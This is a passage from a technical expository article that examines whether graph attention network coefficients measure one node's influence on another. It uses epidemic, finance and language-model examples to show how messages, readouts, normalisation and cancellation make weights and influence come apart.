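# Whether attention coefficients in graph attention networks measure how much one node influences another

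## Graph attention networks and the meanings of influence

A graph attention network is a neural network that makes predictions about items joined in a network, such as people who meet or proteins that bind to one another. It computes a new description of each item from the descriptions of its neighbours, multiplying each neighbour's contribution by an attention coefficient between 0 and 1. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) introduced the design in *Graph Attention Networks*. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?*, called it one of the most popular architectures for graph data and noted that all the popular software libraries used the original formula by default.

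Whether a large attention coefficient indicates that a neighbour has a large influence depends on what else happens to the neighbour's contribution on its way to the output. It also depends on what "influence" means, and people use the word in at least five senses. The interpretation is natural because the coefficients are learned in training and can be read directly off the trained model.

### How the network updates a node

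A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. In a model of an epidemic, for example, each node could be a person, and an edge could join two people who meet regularly. Every node has features, a list of numbers describing it. Here the list could be a single number, 0 for a healthy person and 1 for an infected one. An edge from j to i lets the calculation for i use information about j, so a contact that works both ways counts as two edges. The task is to predict each person's chance of being infected at the next time step.

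Murphy, Laurence and Allard (2020), in *Deep learning of contagion dynamics on complex networks*, trained a graph attention network on simulated outbreaks among 1,000 nodes with an average of four neighbours each. In their simplest simulation, a healthy node's chance of infection depended only on how many of its neighbours were infected, and infected nodes recovered at a constant rate.

Most networks for graph data work by message passing. For each receiving node i, the network collects one vector from every neighbour j, combines these vectors into one, and computes i's new features from the result. Older designs often treat all neighbours alike, for instance by taking a plain average. A graph attention network takes a weighted sum and learns the weights. Stripped to essentials, the update is

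z_i = Σ_j a_ij m_j, followed by output_i = readout(z_i).

The message m_j is the vector that comes from neighbour j. In the original design, it is j's features multiplied by a learned matrix shared by all nodes. To get the attention coefficient a_ij, the network computes a raw attention score from the features of i and j together, then maps it into the range from 0 to 1. The aggregate z_i is the weighted sum of the messages, and the readout is whatever turns that sum into a prediction. Veličković and colleagues count node i among its own neighbours, so it gets a coefficient too, whereas Murphy and colleagues add i's features to the sum without a coefficient.

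One round of this update is a layer. Networks usually stack several layers, with each layer's output serving as the next layer's features, so after two layers a person's prediction can draw on the contacts of their contacts. Each layer usually has several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the update, each with its own coefficients and message matrix. The layer joins the heads' results end to end, or averages them if it is the last layer.

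Each attention head in each layer computes its own coefficient for an edge, so "the coefficient of an edge" is ambiguous. Veličković and colleagues sorted scientific papers by topic using a model with eight heads in the first layer and one in the second, which gives each edge nine coefficients. Their model for protein networks had three layers with four, four and six heads, which gives each edge fourteen.

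Even with one layer and one head, neighbour j adds a_ij times m_j to the sum, so its contribution depends on its message as well as its coefficient. Suppose j has a coefficient of 0.8 and a message of 0.1, while another neighbour k has a coefficient of 0.2 and a message of 3. Then j contributes 0.08 and k contributes 0.6, more than seven times as much with a quarter of the weight. The coefficient also cannot be negative, so the message and the readout alone determine whether a neighbour raises or lowers i's predicted risk.

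### Coefficients read as influence

"Graph Attention Networks", the paper that introduced the method, says only that "analyzing the learned attentional weights may lead to benefits in interpretability", and points to machine translation, where researchers had already analyzed attention weights in this way. It includes a map of a citation network in which the thickness of each edge reflects its coefficients, summed over eight heads and both directions. The paper leaves interpretation of the map for future work and says that doing it properly "will require further domain knowledge about the dataset under study".

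Later users went further. Schapke, Tavares and Recamonde-Mendoza (2020), in *EPGAT*, trained a graph attention network to predict which genes an organism cannot survive without, using networks of interacting proteins from four species. They described the coefficient as "the influence that a gene j causes in the classification of another gene". They plotted the coefficients for a well-connected part of the human network and concluded from the plot that genes with few connections barely affect their neighbours' predictions, while highly connected ones affect them greatly. They do not report removing a neighbour from the trained model and checking whether a prediction changed. They did filter out less certain interactions, but they reran the whole experiment at each threshold and measured overall accuracy, which does not show whether a given coefficient was right.

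A similar reading appears in finance. Fanshawe, Masih and Cameron (2025), in *Forecasting Equity Correlations with Hybrid Transformer Graph Neural Network*, forecast how closely pairs of S&P 500 stocks would move together over the next ten days. Their model has three graph attention layers with four heads each. They hold that its attention coefficients "can meaningfully be interpreted as relative influence weights across stocks", because the coefficients act directly on the stock representations that go into the final prediction. That argument seems too quick, because only the last of the three layers feeds the prediction at all directly, and even its output first goes through a further projection and then a small separate network.

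In the literature review of the same paper, Fanshawe and colleagues warn that a high weight does not guarantee that removing a neighbour would materially change the prediction, and in the methods section they add that attention weights "do not imply causality". Yet in their results they treat the weights as evidence about the market. When the average weight between energy stocks jumped from 0.05 to 0.35 during the COVID-19 turmoil, they took this to suggest that the sector had become more dependent on itself. That may be true, but the jump in the weights doesn't establish it.

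Engineers have also read attention coefficients as influence, with a similar caveat. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026), which describes a model of electricity grids, uses last-layer coefficients, averaged over heads and test cases, "to quantify topological influence". It states that attention weights do not by themselves establish causal influence, and offers their correlation with known electrical properties as supporting evidence. The wording can be bolder in epidemic forecasting. In *Computation for Epidemic Prediction with Graph Neural Network by Model Hybridization*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one model's normalised attention score between two regions as the "transmission risk" of region j to region i, which is a claim about disease rather than about the model.

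Murphy and colleagues write that a_ij in principle quantifies the influence of j's state on i's outcome, but that in practice the contributions of neighbours that don't matter can cancel out while their coefficients stay above zero, and then this interpretation fails. Some recent work measures coefficients and influence separately. *GraphToolbox* (2026), which presents a framework for testing forecasting models, reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between the coefficients and the measured effect of hiding a neighbour in forecasts of French electricity demand.

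### Five things influence can mean

Whether an attention coefficient measures influence depends on what "influence" means. At least five meanings are in use, and the epidemic gives an example of each.

1. Sensitivity: how fast the output for i changes as one of j's features changes slightly. Example: the rise in person i's predicted risk when person j's measured viral load goes up by a tiny amount.
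2. State switch: how much the output changes when j goes from one state to another. Example: i's predicted risk with j infected, minus i's predicted risk with j healthy.
3. Message suppression: how much the output changes when j's message to i becomes zero and all other coefficients stay as they were. Example: i's predicted risk when the model gets nothing from j but weighs i's other contacts as before.
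4. Edge deletion: how much the output changes when the edge disappears and the network recomputes everything that depends on it. Example: i's predicted risk on a contact list that never included j.
5. Causal effect: how much the real outcome for i would change if someone intervened on j in the real system. Example: the infections i would have avoided had j stayed at home.

Sensitivity has the most settled definition. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the influence of one node on another using the derivatives of the second node's final features with respect to the first node's input features. It sums the absolute values of these derivatives, then divides by the total over all nodes to get shares. Applied to the prediction instead of the final features, this is the first item above. The definition covers any node within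 reach of the stacked layers, not only direct neighbours. Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so a neighbour that lowers i's risk counts the same as one that raises it. Derivatives also describe only small changes. A computer can still calculate one for a feature that records a person as either healthy or infected, even though that feature cannot change by a small amount.

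A state switch measures something closer to what an epidemiologist would want to know, but the result depends on the states of i's other neighbours. Suppose each infected contact independently has a 20% chance of infecting i. The first infected contact raises i's risk from 0 to 20%, the second to 36% and the third to about 49%. So j's infection adds 20, 16 or 13 points, depending on whether none, one or two of i's other contacts are already infected. In another of the simulations by Murphy and colleagues, meant to resemble the spread of a social behaviour, adoption by many neighbours hinders further adoption, so one more adopting neighbour can lower the probability that i adopts. Even with a perfect model, then, j's influence on i in this sense isn't a fixed property of the edge between them.

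The distinction between message suppression and edge deletion comes from *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026), which points out that "removing an edge" can refer to either. The two have different effects when the coefficients of the remaining neighbours depend on which edges exist, as they do in standard graph attention. There, the coefficients around a node must sum to 1, so deleting an edge increases the remaining ones. Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either version is correct, and it is hard to see how either could be without a more specific question.

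Suppressing a contact's message is also different from switching the contact to the healthy state. A healthy contact still sends a message, which may be far from zero. Setting the message to zero gives the model an input that may not match any person in the training data.

A toy model shows how much the answers can differ. Let i have two contacts, j and k, both infected, each with a coefficient of 0.5 whatever their state. An infected contact sends the message 1 and a healthy one sends 0.2, with values in between if the feature varies smoothly. The readout squares the aggregate and multiplies it by 0.4, so the predicted risk starts at 0.40. The sensitivity to j's feature is then 0.32 per unit. Switching j to healthy lowers the risk by about 0.26, and suppressing j's message lowers it by 0.30. Deleting the edge from j changes nothing, because k's coefficient rises to 1 and k sends the same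 message that j did. Each result is correct for a different question about j's influence, although j's coefficient starts at 0.5 in every case.

Sensitivity and the effects of state switches, suppression and deletion are all properties of the model, so anyone who has the trained network can compute them exactly without further data about the world. None of them determines the causal effect of one person on another. Suppose i and j never infect each other but share an office with an unrecorded third person who infects them both, j usually a few days earlier. A model will predict i's infections better if it uses j's. It may give the edge between them a high coefficient, and deleting that edge may sharply lower i's predicted risk, even though keeping j at home would not protect i.

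A node can also influence another despite having a low attention coefficient. If j and k live together and are nearly always ill at the same time, a model can predict i's infections from k alone and give j a coefficient near zero, even if j is the one who infects i.

Accurate forecasts do not show that a model's attention coefficients measure influence. When Murphy and colleagues trained their model on COVID-19 cases in Spanish provinces, a comparison model that treated every province as independent performed about as well. They suggest that confinement had made travel between provinces matter less. The result also means that a model can forecast a province well without learning anything true about the neighbouring ones.

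In some cases, a node's influence on the model's output matches its causal influence in the world. In a simulated outbreak, the researcher wrote the infection rule and the model's input includes every relevant state. A network that has learned the rule correctly will then give the right causal answer when one switches j from healthy to infected in its input. We can draw this conclusion only because we know how the data arose, and the attention coefficients do not contain that knowledge. For contact records from a real epidemic, it has to come from outside the model, for instance from an experiment or an argument that nothing important went unrecorded.

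## From scores to coefficients: softmax shares and logistic gates

An attention coefficient begins as a raw score for a pair of nodes. The meaning of a coefficient of 0.25 depends on how the network converts scores into coefficients. In the original graph attention network, the coefficients of a node's neighbours sum to 1. Murphy and colleagues' network for epidemics computes each neighbour's coefficient separately, so the sum is not fixed. In their basic form, both designs rank any two neighbours in the same order for every node that receives from both.

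### The original computation

In the design of Veličković and colleagues, a node with features h sends the message W h, where W is the shared learned matrix. To score the edge from j to i, the network puts W h_i and W h_j end to end and takes a weighted sum of all the entries, again with learned weights. This sum splits into a number r_i that depends only on the receiver and a number t_j that depends only on the sender. Next comes LeakyReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The result is the attention score:

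s_ij = LeakyReLU(r_i + t_j).

Finally, softmax turns the scores around node i into coefficients:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum of the terms over i's neighbours, including i itself, makes the coefficients add up to 1.

Suppose r_i is 0.5 and i has three neighbours with sender terms of 1, −0.2 and −1.5. For simplicity, this example leaves out i itself. Adding r_i to each term gives 1.5, 0.3 and −1. LeakyReLU changes only the last, to −0.2. The exponentials are about 4.48, 1.35 and 0.82, so the coefficients are about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.12.

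Softmax coefficients depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which the division would cancel. Andreoli (2019) pointed out in *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* that the receiver's term would be redundant without LeakyReLU, because it adds the same amount to every score around i.

### The logistic version

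Murphy and colleagues start with a small neural network that turns each node's state into a feature vector ξ_i, with 32 entries in their simulations. The coefficient is

a_ij = logistic[A(ξ_i) + B(ξ_j) + C(ψ_ij)], where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

A, B and C are learned weighted sums, each with a constant added, and each produces a single number. The edge features ψ_ij describe the connection itself, such as how many people travel between two provinces. If the data contain nothing of the kind, the model leaves C out. The logistic function turns −2 into 0.12, 0 into 0.5 and 2 into 0.88, and it never quite reaches 0 or 1. The aggregate is then

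z_i = ξ_i + Σ_j a_ij ξ_j.

The message from j is its feature vector. A second small network turns z_i into the prediction. Several attention modules run in parallel, like the heads of the original design. The simplest simulation has two, and the model of Spain has five, one for each mode of transport.

Murphy and colleagues dropped the sum-to-one rule because it turns the update into an average. They accept that averaging often makes sense when connected nodes tend to have similar features, but infection risk depends on the number of infected neighbours. In their simplest simulation, each infected neighbour independently has a 4% chance of infecting a healthy node, so the risk with ℓ infected neighbours is 1 − 0.96^ℓ.

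Suppose one healthy person has three contacts, two of them infected, and another has nineteen, ten of them infected. The original design includes each person in their own neighbourhood, so both neighbourhoods are half infected and half healthy. If the only feature is a node's state, softmax attention produces the same aggregate for both people, whatever parameters it has learned, even though their true risks are 7.8% and 33.5%. A logistic model can distinguish them because ten infected contacts add five times as much to the sum as two do.

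In *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation*, Zhang and Xie (2019) proved more generally that softmax attention produces the same output when every member of a neighbourhood is repeated the same number of times. They also tested an extreme case by giving all nodes identical features in two collections of Reddit graphs. A model with the original attention scored 50.00% on one and 20.00% on the other, the same as random guessing. Multiplying each weighted average by the number of nodes in it raised these scores to 92.57% and 57.22%.

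Another of their repairs adds 1 to every coefficient before the weighted sum, and works about as well on the first collection. This makes the coefficients harder to interpret, because a neighbour whose softmax coefficient is close to 0 still contributes its whole message.

Murphy and colleagues trained several network designs on the same simulated outbreaks. The original graph attention network failed to learn the infection probabilities, as did networks that took the mean or the maximum over neighbours. Their own design succeeded, but so did a plain sum with no attention coefficients. This suggests that summing over neighbours explains most of their design's success, so its accuracy is little evidence that its coefficients are informative.

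### What a coefficient of 0.25 means

Suppose node i has four neighbours with equal scores. Under softmax, again leaving out i itself, each gets a coefficient of 0.25. If a fifth neighbour with the same score is added, each gets 0.20. If the fifth neighbour's score is instead 2 points higher, the original four drop to 0.09 each, although their features and their connections to i have not changed. Under the logistic version, four neighbours with scores of 0 each keep a coefficient of 0.5 when a fifth with the same score is added, and the total rises from 2 to 2.5.

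A softmax coefficient is a relative share. Veličković and colleagues introduced the softmax to make coefficients "easily comparable across different nodes", and it does put them on a common scale from 0 to 1. But 0.25 is exactly an equal share among four neighbours and ten times an equal share among forty. Multiplying each coefficient by the number of neighbours corrects for this, but it doesn't recover the overall level of the scores. Four scores of −3 and four scores of 3 both give coefficients of 0.25. If node i has only one neighbour and is not counted as its own neighbour, that one neighbour gets a coefficient of 1, however low its score.

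In large neighbourhoods, the shares are small unless the scores differ widely. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if n scores differ by at most δ, every softmax coefficient lies between exp(−δ)/n and exp(δ)/n. In one protein network that Brody and colleagues used as a benchmark, the average node has 597 neighbours. If the scores around such a node differ by at most 2, no coefficient can exceed about 0.012. Keeping only the edges with coefficients above 0.1 would therefore mostly select edges into nodes with few neighbours.

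A logistic coefficient is an absolute gate. A value of 0.9 means that 90% of ξ_j enters the sum, regardless of i's other neighbours, and within one module this meaning doesn't depend on how many neighbours a node has. The coefficient doesn't determine how much the prediction changes, since contributions can cancel later, as Murphy and colleagues warn.

Because the gate does not depend on i's other neighbours, it also cannot represent an influence that does. In the earlier example of independent infections, j's infection added less to i's risk when more of i's other contacts were infected. The logistic coefficient would be the same in every case, and the readout would have to account for the difference. A softmax coefficient does respond to the other contacts, but it would also fall if i gained a healthy contact, which does not change the true effect of j's infection.

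### One ranking for every receiver

The scores of two neighbours j and k of node i contain the same receiver term r_i, and both LeakyReLU and softmax preserve order. So a_ij is larger than a_ik exactly when t_j is larger than t_k, whatever the value of r_i. The coefficients of j and k therefore have the same order at every node that receives from both. The table below gives the coefficients of the three neighbours from the first example for three receivers.

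| Receiver's term | Sender term 1 | Sender term −0.2 | Sender term −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The receiver affects only how uneven the coefficients are, and only within limits. LeakyReLU keeps at least a fifth of the difference between any two sums, so the ratio between the first two coefficients lies between 1.27 and 3.32 for every possible receiver.

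*DeepInf* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) notes this property and uses it. Its model predicts whether a user of a social network will do something, such as retweet a post, from what people nearby in the network have done. Each attention head amounts to one score per user, so the paper colours a network by that score to show which users the head favours. In examples from the news site Digg, one head favoured the user whose behaviour the model was predicting, another favoured users who had already voted for the story, and a third favoured those who had not.

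Brody and colleagues saw the same property as a serious defect. They proved that a layer of the original design always computes what they call static attention, in which one node gets the highest score from every receiver. Their alternative, GATv2, changes the order of operations:

s_ij = v · LeakyReLU(W [h_i, h_j]).

Here [h_i, h_j] is the two nodes' feature vectors joined end to end, and v is a learned list of weights. The original design adds up the weighted features and then applies LeakyReLU to the resulting number. GATv2 first computes many combinations of the two nodes' features, applies LeakyReLU to each, and then adds up the results.

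A case with one feature per node shows why the order matters. Let W produce two mixtures, h_i − h_j and h_j − h_i, and let both weights in v be −1. One mixture is positive and the other is its negative, so the score is −0.8 times the distance between h_i and h_j. Each node then gives its largest coefficient to the neighbour whose feature is closest to its own, so different receivers can rank the same neighbours differently, which is impossible in the original formula whatever its parameters.

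To test the difference, Brody and colleagues designed a lookup task. Each graph has k "key" nodes, each with a letter and a number, and k "query" nodes that have only a letter. Every query is connected to every key, and the model has to find the number that goes with each query's letter. The pairing of letters and numbers changes from graph to graph, so the model can't memorise it.

With one head, the original design failed to fit even the training graphs at any value of k. In the plotted example, which had ten queries, the same key had the largest coefficient for every query. With eight heads, the original design fitted the training graphs but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 with a single head reached 100% accuracy on both training and new graphs, even with k = 100.

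The task is artificial, and the gains on real data were smaller. On the protein benchmark, GATv2 raised the score from 70.8 to 77.2 with one head and from 78.6 to 79.5 with eight, though the one-head results varied widely between runs. Extra heads probably make up for part of the limitation, because each head has its own ranking. Brody and colleagues advise that the original design is sufficient if a problem has one global ranking of influential nodes.

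Without edge features, the logistic coefficient is logistic[A(ξ_i) + B(ξ_j)]. Because the logistic function preserves order, B(ξ_j) alone determines how i's neighbours rank, as it does with softmax. But the logistic formula has no normalisation to cancel the receiver's term, so A(ξ_i) raises or lowers all the gates around i together.

Suppose A is 1 for a healthy receiver and −3 for an infected one, while B is 1 for an infected sender and −1 for a healthy one. A healthy person then has gates of 0.88 for infected contacts and 0.50 for healthy ones, and an infected person has gates of 0.12 and 0.02. That would suit the simulation, where recovery doesn't depend on contacts. But the model could not give larger gates both to infected contacts when i is healthy and to healthy contacts when i is infected.

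In that simulation the only input is whether each node is healthy or infected, so a module's coefficients can take at most four values in the whole network, one for each combination of receiver and sender states. Every infected contact of every healthy person gets the same coefficient. This is correct for a simulated disease that spreads equally well along all edges, but it means a map of the coefficients would contain no more information than a map of who is infected.

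Edge features remove the restriction because C(ψ_ij) can differ between two edges from the same sender. Murphy and colleagues had such features for travel between regions, in both simulated data and data from Spain, but not for their three simulations of contagion between individuals.

Without edge features, the order of the coefficients in either design depends on the senders, not on their relationships with the receiver. Suppose Anna lives with Ben and works with Carl, while Dora lives with Carl and works with Ben. If the model gives Ben a higher coefficient than Carl for Anna, it must do the same for Dora, even if the disease spreads through sharing a home. Ben's coefficient is higher because of something about Ben, such as being infected, not because of his closeness to Anna. GATv2 could rank the two men differently for Anna and Dora if the node features included home addresses, and the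 logistic version could do so with an edge feature such as hours spent together.

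## Cancellation: how weight and influence come apart

A neighbour's contribution can make no difference to the prediction even when its coefficient is large, and a neighbour can matter a great deal with a coefficient close to zero.

Murphy and colleagues warn that the contributions of irrelevant neighbours can cancel out. If they are right, a large coefficient doesn't prove that neighbour j matters. Their argument doesn't apply to coefficients near zero, though these can mislead for other reasons.

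The worked examples here use invented numbers. They show what the formulas allow, and trained networks may or may not behave that way.

### A large weight without influence

In the simplest simulation by Murphy and colleagues, a contact affects a person's next state only if the person is healthy and the contact is infected. They expected coefficients close to 1 for such pairs and close to 0 for all others. But in the trained networks, healthy contacts of healthy people could also have coefficients above zero. They think the likely cause is a non-sparse representation, meaning a feature vector with many non-zero entries even for a neighbour that does not matter. They do not trace the cancellation through a trained network.

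An example with two-entry messages shows how contacts with equal coefficients could contribute different amounts to the readout. Suppose a healthy contact sends (2, −1), an infected one sends (2, 1), and both have a coefficient of 0.8. The readout begins by adding the first entry to twice the second. The healthy contact adds (1.6, −0.8) to the aggregate, which the readout turns into 1.6 − 1.6 = 0. The infected contact adds (1.6, 0.8), which becomes 1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2.

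Suppressing the healthy contact's message would therefore not change the prediction. With logistic attention, deleting the edge would not change it either, because the other coefficients stay the same. Yet the healthy contact has the same coefficient as the infected one.

A sparser representation would not necessarily help. If a healthy contact sent (0, 0) and an infected one sent (0, 2), the same readout at a coefficient of 0.8 would again give 0 for the healthy contact and 3.2 for the infected one. The healthy contact's coefficient would multiply a vector of zeros, so its value would not affect the prediction.

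The negative entry in the first example could not occur in the network that Murphy and colleagues trained on the simplest simulation, because its features come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. But a healthy message of (2, 1) and an infected message of (4, 0), with readout weights of 1 and −2, also give 0 and 4 before they are multiplied by the attention coefficients. The cancellation then happens entirely in the readout, because non-negative features multiplied by positive coefficients cannot cancel when they are summed.

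A different network could make the same predictions with coefficients that are easier to interpret. It would give healthy contacts a coefficient of 0 and infected ones a coefficient of 1 (a logistic gate can only come very close to these values), and multiply the readout's weights by 0.8. Leaving aside i's own features, the contributions are again 0 and 3.2. Both networks fit every possible training set equally well, so more data would not favor one over the other.

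Murphy and colleagues compare this to a regression with too many parameters for the data to determine. For example, a regression that predicts a child's weight from height in both centimetres and inches can divide the effect of height between the two coefficients in infinitely many ways. The fit is the same each time, so nobody should read much into either coefficient.

When two solutions fit the data equally well, other parts of the training setup can determine which one the model learns. Murphy and colleagues trained with weight decay, a small penalty on large parameters. If anything, this probably favours the solution whose coefficients are harder to interpret, because a gate of 0.5 needs a score of 0, while a gate of 0.01 needs a score of −4.6, which tends to require larger parameters. Murphy and colleagues suggest penalising the coefficients themselves instead. *GATE* (2024) describes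 a related difficulty with softmax attention, where switching neighbours off requires large attention parameters that are hard to reach through training.

### Messages that the readout cannot see

The healthy contact's message disappears because of the readout's first step, which is usually a matrix multiplication. If R is that matrix, then

R z_i = Σ_j a_ij R m_j.

The rest of the network receives only R m_j, the projected message. The null space of R is the set of vectors that R maps to zero. In the first example, R is the single row (1, 2), and its null space is all multiples of (2, −1), which include the healthy message. Any message splits into a part in the null space and a remainder, and only the remainder can affect the prediction, however long the null-space part is and however large its attention coefficient.

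The model that Murphy and colleagues trained on COVID-19 in Spain has a readout that starts by reducing 32 features to 16. The matrix that does this has a null space of at least 16 dimensions, so messages can vary in at least 16 independent directions without affecting the forecast. We can't tell from this how much of the actual messages lies in those directions.

In the network for the simplest simulation, the readout's first matrix is 32 × 32, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. A message could still disappear at the next step, the readout's ReLU. Suppose one of the matrix's 32 outputs is −3 and j's contribution raises it to −1. The ReLU outputs zero either way, so j has no influence through that number. If another contact had already raised it to 0, j's contribution would raise it to 2 and could change the prediction. The ReLU therefore removes j's contribution only while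 i's other contacts are in certain states.

A different ambiguity can arise even if the readout receives every message in full, because different weights may produce the same weighted sum. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token receives a softmax-weighted sum of messages from other tokens, much as a node does from its neighbours.

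Infinitely many sets of softmax weights provably give the same weighted sum of messages if there are at least two more tokens than entries in a message. With logistic gates, one more token is enough, because the gates don't have to sum to 1.

Suppose three neighbours send the messages (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each set of gates below produces the aggregate (1, 1).

| Gate on (1, 0) | Gate on (0, 1) | Gate on (1, 1) |
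|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the coefficients are read as influence, the third neighbour hardly matters in the second row but matters nine times as much as either of the others in the third. No readout could tell the rows apart, because they produce the same aggregate. Suppressing a message has different effects in different rows, so the coefficients still describe something about each network's internal computation, but the prediction for this input can't confirm what they describe.

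Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction called effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels in the sum. In this example, the effective attention weights are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 for every row.

Researchers had noticed that in BERT, an early transformer language model, the token that separates two passages of text received a great deal of attention in the middle layers. This peak disappeared in effective attention. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, the number of entries in a BERT message, and became less correlated as texts grew longer.

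*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that effective attention is hard to interpret because its values can be negative and need not sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues had acknowledged both points, but added that the signs might carry useful information. The sum doesn't matter for logistic gates, which need not sum to 1 anyway, but it is still hard to say what a negative gate would mean.

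With 32 features and an average of four neighbours, the networks for simulated epidemics seem to avoid this ambiguity. A possible exception is when a node's only input is whether it is healthy or infected, because only two different messages then exist. Two infected contacts with gates of 0.9 and 0.5 would give the same aggregate as two with gates of 0.7. However, the formula without edge features gives identical contacts identical gates, so it could not produce the unequal pair.

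Parallel attention modules bring some of the ambiguity back. Murphy and colleagues report that non-zero coefficients on irrelevant contacts seem to become more of a problem as the number of modules grows, possibly because every module multiplies the same feature vector. If the network averages the modules' outputs, as in the model of Spain, gates of 0.9 and 0.1 on the same neighbour have the same effect as two gates of 0.5.

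### Neighbours that offset one another

Contributions from different neighbours can also cancel. Suppose j is an infected colleague whose message is 3, and k is a nurse who hands out masks and whose message is −3. Each has a gate of 0.5, and the readout adds the aggregate to a baseline score for i's risk. The contributions are 1.5 and −1.5, so the aggregate is zero.

Suppressing the colleague's message lowers the score by 1.5, suppressing the nurse's raises it by 1.5, and suppressing both leaves it unchanged. Whether the two neighbours appear to matter therefore depends on whether someone tests them separately or together. The coefficients are not misleading about either neighbour individually, unlike the healthy contact's coefficient in the first example. But adding them up would suggest that the pair has a large joint influence, when it has none.

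Two messages can cancel without being opposites. If the colleague sends (1, 0) and the nurse sends (0, 1), the aggregate contains both, and a readout with weights of 1 and −1 cancels them.

Exact cancellation is probably rare, but partial cancellation does occur in trained language models. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much each token's weighted message adds to the sum in the direction of the sum itself. In the notation for graphs, with |m| for the length of a vector, their measure is

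c_ij = a_ij × (|m_j| / |z_i|) × cos(m_j, z_i).

The cosine is 1 if the message points the same way as the aggregate, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. The values for all tokens sum to 1, and a token's value is negative if its message points against the aggregate.

In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in this measure across all tokens. This is largely because the first token of each text receives a lot of attention but contributes little. For the remaining tokens, the weight explained 45%, the weight times the relative message length 58%, and the weight times the cosine 83%. The direction of a message therefore seems to matter more than its length in these models.

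The measure is geometric, so a better fit to it doesn't by itself show anything about influence on the output. Cunningham and Cirone therefore also set messages to zero in four language models, excluding the first token and others like it. Zeroing messages from the tokens with the largest contributions harmed text prediction more than zeroing messages from the tokens with the largest attention weights.

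The first token's message opposed those of other tokens slightly, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the others had an average cosine of about 0.2 among themselves. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's message towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse. The first token therefore matters even though it adds little to the sum, apparently because it offsets the small contributions of many other tokens.

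Dividing each neighbour's gated message by the aggregate gives very large contributions when the messages nearly cancel. With gates of 0.5 and messages of 3 and −2.9, the aggregate is 0.05, and the two neighbours get contributions of 30 and −29. If the messages cancel exactly, the contributions are undefined because the formula divides by zero.

The direction of the aggregate may also differ from the direction that affects the readout's output. In the first example, with one healthy and one infected contact, the aggregate is (3.2, 0) and each contact contributes half of it, but the prediction depends only on the infected contact's message. Length and direction indicate influence only after the readout's first step.

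### A small weight with a large effect

A neighbour with a coefficient near zero can still contribute a lot if its message is large. Neighbour j, with a coefficient of 0.02 and a projected message of 200, contributes 4, while neighbour k, with a coefficient of 0.9 and a projected message of 1, contributes 0.9. Keeping only the edges with coefficients above 0.1 would discard j, which contributes more than k.

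Differences this extreme may be rare. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the lengths of the messages in BERT. The typical deviation from a head's average length was 22%. In the head with the widest relative variation, the longest message was about thirteen times as long as the shortest, so a token with a tenth of another's weight could still contribute more.

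Kobayashi and colleagues found that rare words in BERT tend to have longer messages than common ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and its message length. The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through their shorter messages, which a map of the attention weights would not show. For the separator token, larger weights tended to come with shorter messages (a correlation of −0.69), so a large weight can have little influence even without cancellation between vectors.

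A network can also shift importance between the coefficient and the message during training. Suppose the messages have their own linear map, so training can change their size without changing the scores. If training multiplies j's message by 10 and lowers its score by ln 10 (about 2.3), a logistic gate of 0.02 falls by almost 90%, to about 0.002037. But j's influence is practically the same, because its contribution goes from 0.02 to about 0.02037 times the original message, an increase of less than 2%.

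With logistic attention, this works only for small gates. The same change reduces a gate of 0.9 to 0.47, and the contribution becomes more than five times as large. With softmax attention, the network could lower only j's score. A share of 0.02 again becomes about 0.00204, and all other shares rise by about 1.8%. This makes the whole aggregate 1.8% larger, which the readout could correct exactly.

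Murphy and colleagues' network has no separate map for messages, and multiplying all feature vectors by 10 would also multiply i's own term in the sum. This makes the exchange harder, but perhaps not impossible, because different entries of the vector could serve different purposes.

It might seem better to look at the length of the raw message as well as the coefficient, but that length is partly arbitrary. Mustafa, Bojchevski and Burkholz (2023), in *Are GATs Out of Balance?*, proved that one can rescale a graph attention network without changing its output. Multiply the matrix that produces the messages by 10, then divide the attention parameters of the same layer and the matrix of the next layer by 10. All coefficients and all predictions stay the same, although every message in the first of these layers is now ten times as long. (The proof requires activation functions such as ReLU,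 for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.)

Comparing message lengths across two trained networks is therefore meaningless without accounting for what the next layer does with the messages. Relative lengths within one layer of one network can also change while the network computes the same function, because Mustafa and colleagues proved the result for each entry of the message separately. Multiplying all entries by the same number preserves relative lengths, but one can also multiply only the first entry. If that number is ten, the messages (1, 0) and (0, 1) start with equal lengths and the first becomes ten times as long as the second.

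### Coefficients that change with the neighbour's state

So far, the neighbours' states have stayed fixed. If j's state changes, both its message and its coefficient may change. Let x_j be a number that describes j's state, from 0 for healthy to 1 for infected. For logistic attention, the product rule gives

dz_i/dx_j = a_ij (dm_j/dx_j) + m_j (da_ij/dx_j).

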